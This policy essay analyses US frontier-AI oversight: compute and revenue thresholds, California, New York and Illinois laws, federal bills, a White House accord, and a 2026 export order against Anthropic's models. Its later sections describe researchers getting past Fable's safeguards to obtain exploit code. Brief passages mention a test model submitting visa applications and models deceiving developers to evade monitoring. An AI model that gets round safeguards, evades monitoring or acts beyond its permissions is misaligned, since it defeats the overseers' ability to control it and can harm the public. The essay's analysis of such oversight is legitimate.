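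Research spending would catch those laboratories, because they spend money long before they earn any. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A company's total spending also includes failed experiments, which a count of one model's training leaves out. CSIS notes that DeepSeek's R1 supposedly cost $6 million, but the work that led to it seems to have cost much more.

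Deciding what counts as AI research is difficult. A retailer that spends $2 billion on warehouse robots would object to reporting as a developer of frontier models, and a tax authority or auditor would have to settle the dispute. Private companies don't usually publish their AI research spending, so a regulator would need the power to ask for it.

The number of users is a poor trigger for reporting on the dangers Biden's order listed. Nobody knows the number before release, a model kept inside the company has no outside users, and the developer of an open-weight model can't count people who get copies from one another. A single user is also enough for a biological attack. User numbers are more helpful for harms that grow with popularity, such as biased answers or a fault that stops thousands of businesses at once. The EU already places extra duties on online platforms with more than 45 million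 monthly users in the Union.

The cases in this table are invented, and so is the $1 billion spending test.

| | Compute over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Research spending over $1 billion | Over 45 million users | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab training its next model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for the new model | Only after training |
| New lab with $3 billion and no product | Yes | No | Yes | No | Only after training |
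| Start-up whose 10^25 model reasons at length | No | No | No | No | If testers allow enough inference |
| University model trained on virus genomes | No | No | No | No | If the test covers biology |
| Film company with a huge video generator | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

### Combining tests

A law can require a company to meet all of these tests or any one of them, and that choice matters more than the exact numbers. Requiring all of them protects small companies but makes the law more likely to miss cases its drafters didn't foresee. SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on companies with both high compute and high revenue, so the new lab with $3 billion is exempt from them. A law that covered companies with either high compute or high research spending would include that lab, along with a big spender that had found a way to train strong models with little compute.

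Ord suggests covering models above 10^26 operations of pre-training, and models above about 10^24 that have had the post-training needed for heavy inference. This would cover the start-up in the table, but Ord admits that it would lose some of the clarity that makes thresholds attractive. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggests counting compute used for reinforcement learning, or even inference. Inference would be hard to include in a total, because the amount depends on requests customers make years after training.

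Hooker prefers an index that combines several measures of risk. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* warns that any compute threshold gives developers a reason to stay below it, and an index would be harder to evade by improving on one measure. But someone would have to decide how to weight the measures, and developers would find it hard to predict their scores.

The most promising reporting law would probably use research spending or compute as the first trigger, require tests afterwards, and let officials designate small models they learn about in other ways. Someone would still have to notice the university in the fourth row for its model to be designated.

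### Who changes the number, and in which direction

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that the threshold has to fall once developers can train dangerous models with less compute than it allows. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it. Experience may show that models just above the threshold are safe, and cheaper chips will bring smaller companies over it that can less easily afford the paperwork.

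Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the law is for. If officials want to know about every model that could help with a nerve agent, the threshold should fall, because the dangerous level of ability stays roughly the same while the compute needed to reach it shrinks. If they want early notice of abilities that no model has had before, they need reports on only the largest current training runs, and the threshold should rise as those runs grow. Biden's order mentioned both kinds of danger but set one general threshold.

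Under that order, the Secretary of Commerce could change the technical conditions after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence. The European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. California leaves the decision to its legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to lawmakers if smaller developers began to pose a catastrophic risk, but adding those developers to the law would still have required a new statute. That clause was not in the bill that passed.

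An agency can act faster than a legislature, but it can also quietly make a law ineffective by setting the threshold so high that nobody reaches it. Congress could prevent this by letting the agency lower the threshold freely but requiring a vote to raise it. The FRONTIER Act does nearly the opposite by allowing only increases. Its two-year reviews are also slow. At the rates in the first table, the compute needed for a given ability could fall by a factor of between four and 3,600 between reviews.

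Hooker would avoid the problem with a threshold that adjusts each year to a percentile of the models released. If the law covered the top 5% and developers released 400 models, it would cover 20. If hobbyists then released another 400 small models, it would cover 40, although no model had become more dangerous. Fernhill, planning a run in March, also couldn't know whether it would have to report until the year ended. Basing the percentile on the previous year's models would let Fernhill know in advance, but the threshold would always be a year out of date.

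An outdated threshold can also affect decisions outside the law that sets it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts and regulators might use training compute as a proxy for risk even where no statute sets a threshold. A judge who relied on 10^26 operations in 2030 might wrongly presume that a model just below that level is safe.

Updating the threshold only works while dangerous training still takes an unusual amount of compute. Barnett's limiting case is a catastrophically dangerous model that someone could train on a single consumer graphics card. A threshold low enough to catch it would also cover millions of video game players.

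## Who must report in the United States now

No federal law currently requires developers to file regular reports on their frontier models, so the binding duties come from three states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The federal government relies on a voluntary review before release and an agreement with six companies, though officials don't always describe these as optional. Members of Congress have drafted several bills that would make reporting mandatory.

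### Three state laws

All three laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a company's written plan for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to use or release, and what to do if it is.

Under SB 53, a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". It must publish a short report on each new frontier model by the time of the model's release. If the company's revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, it must publish a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments in each model report. Normally every three months, it must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models that its own staff use. A catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths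 or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The California Department of Technology directs incident reports and the summaries on internal use to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the governor's emergency services office. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from companies above the revenue threshold. A new laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has no product could therefore ignore its duties without risking a fine under this law.

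Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. If foreign spies copied the weights of the country's best model and hurt nobody, its developer would probably not have to report the theft to California. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that counts even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

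New York amended its law to follow California's closely, but with a much shorter reporting deadline. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that companies with more than $500 million in revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and that the state has already opened registration for them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that serves both states will presumably follow New York's deadline in both, so California may also receive reports sooner.

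Illinois's law is similar, but according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is also the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Until then, a state has little evidence of whether a company follows its published framework beyond the company's own account and whistleblower reports.

These duties apply regardless of where a developer has its headquarters. California's definition covers any "person" who trains a frontier model, and the RAISE Act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A Texan developer with customers in both states has to comply with both laws. The Constitution limits how far one state may burden commerce in the others, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from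 pigs kept in cramped pens, even on farms in other states. A duty to hand over documents looks easier to defend than a rule that makes farmers rebuild their barns. California would find it as hard as the federal government would to collect a fine from a developer in Hangzhou with no American assets.

### What officials lost and the public gained

The state laws require quite different information from the rule that BIS proposed in 2024.

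| | BIS proposal | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | Notice up to six months ahead | No notice |
| Large computing clusters | Notice when a company acquires or builds one | No notice |
| Results of safety tests | In confidential answers to BIS | Large developers publish summaries at release |
| Serious incidents | When BIS next sends questions | Within 15 days |
| Risks from models used internally | If BIS asks | Large developers send a summary every three months |
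| Highest penalty | $10,000 and a year in prison | $1 million per violation, for large developers |

Suppose Fernhill, the imaginary Delaware company, decided in March 2026 to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 1 September and release the model on 1 January 2027. Under the BIS proposal, it would have had to notify officials of the run by 15 April. Under SB 53, it becomes a frontier developer when training starts but does not have to announce this. If its revenue is below $500 million and it has no safety incident to report, the first document it must produce is the report it publishes on release day, eight and a half months after the BIS deadline.

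States also get no information from cluster owners. California would have no cloud provider's report to check against a developer's claim that it trained a model with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the state would have to rely on that claim unless the attorney general opened an investigation.

Outsiders can now read documents that BIS would have kept secret. Researchers and competitors can compare what a company promised in its framework with what it did, and California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework. But because each company writes its own framework, it has a reason to keep the wording vague.

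Incident reporting is a clear improvement on the 2024 BIS proposal, even with California's narrow definition. But the reports go to state offices that may not have anyone who can judge whether a model really helps with nerve agents, or the clearances to discuss it with people who can. The BIS proposal would have been better for giving officials early warning of a new capability, while SB 53 is better at exposing a company that ignores its own safety policies. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California carries out the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

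### A voluntary review before release

Executive Order 14409 gave federal agencies until 1 August 2026 to set up a review of models with advanced hacking capabilities. Under the order, as published in the Federal Register, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is a "covered frontier model". The NSA decides after a classified test of the model's hacking capabilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, chosen jointly by the developer and the government. The aim is to give defenders a head start, so that a bank or an electricity company with early access, for example, could look for flaws in its own systems before criminals had the same tool.

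The order replaces Biden's compute threshold with a test of hacking ability alone. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model, and that companies taking part may face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and safety tests. Officials could therefore learn more from this review than from a BIS questionnaire, but only about models whose developers agree to it.

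Anthropic and OpenAI had already voluntarily agreed to give NIST access to major new models for testing before and after release. Those agreements left out some leading developers and did not provide for publishing the results. The new order extends the offer of voluntary testing to other companies and has the NSA decide which models it covers, but the results will still not be public.

### The dispute over licensing

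Under its own terms, Section 3 of the order cannot be the basis for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company that releases a covered model without telling the NSA does not violate the order. Yet OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), one bill that requires approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

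The case for calling this a licence depends on what companies expect to happen if they refuse. In June the government had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model, so developers knew that officials had other powers and were willing to use them. They also want federal contracts, permits for power lines and favourable decisions on chip exports. A request from officials who control all of these is hard to decline, even if the officials never mention them. The disclaimer also applies only to section 3 and does not affect the government's authority under other laws.

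The administration can reply that companies cooperate because the review is useful to them. The NSA may find a weakness that the developer missed, and no company wants its new model to shut down a hospital. Trump's order calls its policy "working collaboratively with the private sector". A statutory licence would probably be slower, because a company would have to wait even if the agency missed its own deadlines, whereas a confident developer can still go ahead under the voluntary scheme.

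The administration is legally right, but in practice the informal system differs little from a licence for a company that sells to the government. The difference is larger for a start-up that doesn't. In one respect the informal system is worse. An applicant for a licence usually knows the criteria and can challenge a refusal in court, but a developer that agrees to hold back a model after a telephone call has no decision to appeal against. The order also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government.

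### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In late September 2026, Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for very advanced AI, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest owners of computing clusters, did not sign.

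Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, said the companies would review risks internally, then bring in outside auditors and evaluators, whose reports their boards would independently review. He called the accord "a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The main reader of an audit is therefore the company's own board. A director who learns of a serious problem can act faster than any regulator, but may also have strong financial reasons to keep it quiet.

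A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for carrying out the accord. Its chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). US stockbrokers already have such a body, which can fine its members, but it works under a securities law and a government regulator. Without a similar law, an AI version could do little about a company that resigned from it.

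The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned AI companies that week that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". In effect, they told companies that incident reporting was mandatory, but they named no penalty and discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. Stan reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) that their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

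The reporting system did not exist yet. The Force assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build a way for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). This covers far more than California's law, under which the visa applications, for example, would probably not count as a critical safety incident if nobody was hurt. Federal officials want the broader information and could use it better than a state emergency office, but so far their only means of getting it is a warning.

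Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, note that the Force also commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biology and the control of models. The administration has thus returned to much the same concerns that Biden's order listed in 2023.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

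- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor as late as December 31. The timetable doesn't say when the auditor must finish, and the board meeting is only a goal. Even so, if the companies do what they promised, outside auditors will start work at all six about a year before Illinois requires any audits. The auditors will need access to test results and staff, and some of their findings may later reach officials through Michael's reporting system.

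### What a company could be punished for

The accord is not legally binding, though Trump has called it "morally binding", so no court will fine a company for missing the auditor deadline. Executive Order 14409 and the Force's October warning do not legally bind companies either, and the warning cites no statute that a slow company would break. SB 53 is the binding law in December 2026, and the RAISE Act and SB 315 become binding in January. BIS could also send AI companies a compulsory survey while the Defense Production Act remains in force, but only if officials choose to issue one.

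A company that breaks a promise can still face legal consequences. If it writes its new controls into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California can fine it for ignoring them. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against companies that deceive their customers, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. If Meta falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, its shareholders could probably do more about it than the White House could under the accord. These laws apply much more readily to false statements than to silence, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

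### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could replace this mixture with a statute. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four co-sponsors, two from each party. Under the bill, a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would run the system.

The July bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 53 and adds two tiers of companies. It counts total revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates.

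| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report incidents |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register, publish a safety framework, hire an annual auditor, and summarise the risks of internal use every three months |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verifier to assess whether the company's safety measures are good enough |

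The longer period makes it harder for a fast-growing company to avoid being classified as a large developer. A test like California's might have missed Anthropic in 2025, but the company would very probably have been a large developer under the FRONTIER Act by then. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no revenue would still be in the bottom tier, because a developer must meet all the tests to move up.

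Companies would have 72 hours to report an incident once they had reason to believe it had happened. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives also counts any theft of frontier model weights as an incident, even if no one is hurt, which closes the gap in California's definition. Failing to report could cost up to $1 million a day. A company that hid a theft for a month would risk a fine of $30 million, which OpenAI could tolerate but would be serious for a start-up.

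The bill would require a large developer to register before developing a frontier model, but the developer would have to give only its owners, addresses and contacts. It would not have to say when it will train its next model or how much compute it will use, so the bill would not bring back the advance notices that BIS wanted. The bill also places no separate duty on the owners of clusters. Officials would learn most about the largest companies, because licensed verifiers would have access to those companies' unredacted records and report to the under secretary at least every six months.

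Unlike the BIS proposal, the bill has no nationality test. It covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which in US law means commerce between states or between the United States and other countries. A Chinese company that sells access to its model in America would be a frontier developer if the model was above the threshold. Its tier is less clear, because the bill counts only development spending in interstate or foreign commerce. A company that spent $2 billion on Chinese chips and Chinese engineers could argue that none of this spending was in commerce with the United States. If that argument succeeded, the company would escape the heavier duties that an American company with the same budget would face.

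### Stopping a dangerous model

Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary could order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days, and a final order, which needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. By issuing one after the other, the secretary could keep a model offline for about four and a half months before needing a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day.

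The bill would also restrain the government by making such orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could perhaps still cite another ground, such as export control. A company that received an informal request could ask for a written order with reasons instead. Developers might well prefer that, even though the bill gives the government a power that Executive Order 14409 disclaims.

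Trahan released a revised version in November, without Obernolte formally on it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that it adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own more powerful successors. It also sets a federal minimum that states may exceed. It still contains no binding federal safety standards, so a verifier would have to judge a company's safety measures without them.

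Two more bills appeared at about the same time. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill would include incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Its sponsors had a discussion draft by early December but have not yet introduced it. In the Senate, Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act. In September, he had argued for independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

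| | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, November | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Three Republicans, three Democrats | Trahan, a Democrat | Two Democrats, one Republican | Schiff, a Democrat |
| Who assesses | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies | Private verifiers |
| Power to stop a model | Emergency orders | Government can block dangerous models | Government can block models before release | No release without approval |
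| Stronger state laws | Overridden if closely related | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, since companies could not release a model until the government approved it. The SAFE AI Act draft goes further than the other bills in a different way. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to developing them. If those inputs include compute, as they presumably do, the government could use a training compute figure as a ceiling, whereas Biden's order used one only to decide who had to report. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could even use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

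Government evaluators would also see models before a company used them internally, which matters if the most dangerous systems never reach the public. But most of the draft's measures would not start until 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, when the models on the market would be very different. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, so for more than a year the government could stop a model without the new tests it would need to decide when to do so.

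The choice between private verifiers and government staff depends largely on money and skill. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues that a competitive market of verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. Competition may also weaken oversight, because a company that chooses and pays its verifier will be tempted to pick a lenient one. The July bill tries to prevent this by revoking the licence of a verifier that misses serious failures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar proposal from OpenAI, suggests that with roughly five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. It adds that a required assessment has real force only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to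 keep up with every release. Five companies don't seem enough to support much of a market, so government testing looks like the better choice if Congress will pay for it.

### One national law or several state laws

Congress and the White House have tried for more than a year to limit what states may require. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. The commission was created to regulate radio and telephones, and its power over AI models is doubtful. SB 53 remains in force unless a court strikes it down or a valid federal law or regulation displaces it.

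Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The narrower July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing "new" duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The Foundation for American Innovation reads this as overriding new state laws, but Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targeted. States would have kept their laws on AI use and child protection.

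The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act argued for a single national framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). A company that loses control of a model in January 2027 may have to work out whether the event counts as an incident under several laws and meet different deadlines, while its engineers have more urgent work. Federal officials are also better placed than three state offices to judge a report on a nerve agent and keep it secret. In June, OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", under which Congress would write the three state laws into federal law and then override the states.

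The July bill gave existing large developers a year after enactment to publish a framework. If it had overridden SB 53 immediately, a company could have taken its framework down and had no duty to replace it for months. Some who welcomed the bill asked Congress not to override state laws until the federal replacements were ready. States can also act when the federal government won't. In November, California released proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories, which go well beyond anything in SB 53.

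A federal minimum would avoid most of this problem, and all three proposals now include one. Companies would still face several sets of paperwork, but states can reduce the burden by accepting the same documents. SB 53 already partly allows this. A developer can meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has approved, and the Department of Technology must align its recommended definitions with federal ones where that serves the law's purposes.

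The bills have little time left. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. Democrats will control the next Congress, which helps sponsors such as Trahan and Schiff, but Trump could veto whatever they pass.

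## How US law reaches models and chips used abroad

A report on a training run describes a model before anyone uses it. Under BIS's 2024 proposal, officials would have learned months ahead that Fernhill, the imaginary Delaware company, planned to train a very large model, and they could have asked how it would protect the weights. None of the listed topics covered Fernhill's customers, so officials would not have learned from the reports whether a hospital in Lyon or an intelligence officer in Moscow was using the model after its release.

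The US government relies mainly on export controls to influence how models and chips are used abroad. BIS administers these controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations suit chips far better than chatbots because officials wrote them for goods, software and technical information that move from one country to another.

### The company, the weights and the chips

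Suppose someone in Berlin asks Claude to check a program for errors. US law could apply to this exchange in three ways:

- through Anthropic, an American company that must obey American law wherever its customers are
- through the weights, if Anthropic has sent a copy to a server in Germany
- through the chips in that server, because export rules still apply to an advanced chip after it has left the United States

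If a data centre in Indiana answers the request, no weights or chips go abroad, and the government can act only through the company.

US export rules on chips can apply even when no American takes part. A German firm that sells its chips on to Turkey is "re-exporting" them, and one that passes them to a new user inside Germany is making an "in-country transfer". Both can require a US licence. The rules also cover many chips that foreign companies make with US technology, such as those TSMC makes in Taiwan. This is one way the chip supply chain gives the US government leverage over companies that it could not order to report.

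### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release.

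Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and Anthropic's.

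On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company not to give either of two models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign staff and foreigners living in the United States, except lawful permanent residents.

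The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom Lutnick had not told it to cut off.

On 26 June, in a second letter, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. The letter left the restriction on Fable in place, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day, after almost three weeks.

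### Was the danger real?

In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not give Anthropic the evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said officials had described only a narrow "jailbreak", which essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws.

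Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. According to its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could write the same demonstration code. If Amazon's report was the government's only evidence, the stated reason for the order was weak, because Chinese intelligence officers could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

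The government had better grounds for worrying about what might come next. Anthropic says Mythos is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards kept this ability from Fable's users, and Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. An official who had just seen one safeguard fail could reasonably wonder how long the others would last. But the same grounds for worry existed on 9 June, when the government had apparently approved the release.

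Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. This finding is awkward for the government because, according to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had followed from an evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI when a member asked whether BIS had done the analysis.

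Some people suspected a political motive for the June order. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. However, the government also pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, though only Anthropic received an order.

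In its 30 June account, Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to its most capable models, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for their tests. Some of these commitments continued earlier cooperation, so it is hard to know how much Anthropic conceded to get its models back. Officials will learn more from Anthropic than BIS's 2024 proposal would have required any company to report, but other developers have no duty to make the same commitments.

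### A letter in place of a rule

BIS normally controls exports by publishing a list of items and the destinations for which they require a licence. It can act faster by privately telling one company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular kind of transaction now requires a licence. The requirement applies at once, with no public notice or comment.

BIS has often used "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and has sometimes followed them with public rules. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national in the world. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter doesn't need their approval.

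Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in certain countries. The 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never used that power before, according to an expert Reuters consulted.

Neither provision fits the order well. The first is about particular countries, including China and Russia, whereas the order also covered Canadians and Danes. The government could reply that Commerce wanted a worldwide order because location is easy to fake, and an officer in Beijing can open an account that appears to be in Copenhagen. But that doesn't explain why a regulation about a few countries would authorise a worldwide order.

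On the second provision, four House members asked Lutnick in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler later explained that "is informed" letters don't need interagency review. That is a fair answer for section 744.22, but it doesn't obviously settle the matter for emerging technologies.

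### Is answering a prompt an export?

Both provisions also apply only if Anthropic is exporting something. For a user in Toronto, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic sends the model, or some controlled technology, out of the country when the model answers a prompt. For a Canadian in Boston, nothing leaves the country, so Commerce would have to rely on the deemed export rule.

Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. If an American company gives a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer in its Texas office, that counts as exporting the design to India. The company may need a licence, unless the engineer is a US permanent resident.

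Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts BIS's 2016 explanation that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a "release", and that merely having potential access to technology is not one either. For a release to occur, the recipient has to learn something about the technology itself. A customer who asks Fable to repair a program gets the repaired program but never sees the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers.

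BIS had also told companies in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no code or technology. Mayer Brown reports that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items covered by its regulations. Critics of the order take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power, but the opinions are better evidence, because Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove a doubt.

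Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that an order of this kind might control.

| What the order controls | Whom it affects | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who can copy or study them, and servers abroad | Probably |
| Particular answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who receive them | Arguably |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Probably not, on BIS's earlier view |

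A control on a model's weights would be the easiest to defend, because the weights are the technology. But it would hardly affect ordinary users, who never receive the weights, and it might exclude some of the foreign researchers best able to repair the model's safeguards.

### The case for Commerce

Commerce could use distillation to argue that access amounts to a release. If a Chinese laboratory can copy much of Fable's ability by training on the model's answers, selling it those answers differs little in practice from sending it the technology. Anthropic itself has complained about foreign laboratories copying models this way.

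The Harvard essay answers by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which is very hard to read. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of that laborious reconstruction doesn't count as a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should.

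Commerce has a more promising argument based on the model's answers. The export regulations define technology roughly as information necessary for the development, production or use of a controlled item, and software for breaking into computers can be a controlled item. If Fable wrote detailed instructions for building such software and sent them to a user in Moscow, Anthropic would have released that information to a foreign person, whether or not the user had seen the weights.

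That could justify a ban on certain answers. To justify a ban on the whole model, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop dangerous answers, so that only a complete shutdown was safe. The legal question then depends on a technical one, on which Anthropic seems to have had the stronger evidence. The letter doesn't help Commerce's case either, because Lutnick did not identify any controlled item that Fable's answers would help someone build, and he imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name.

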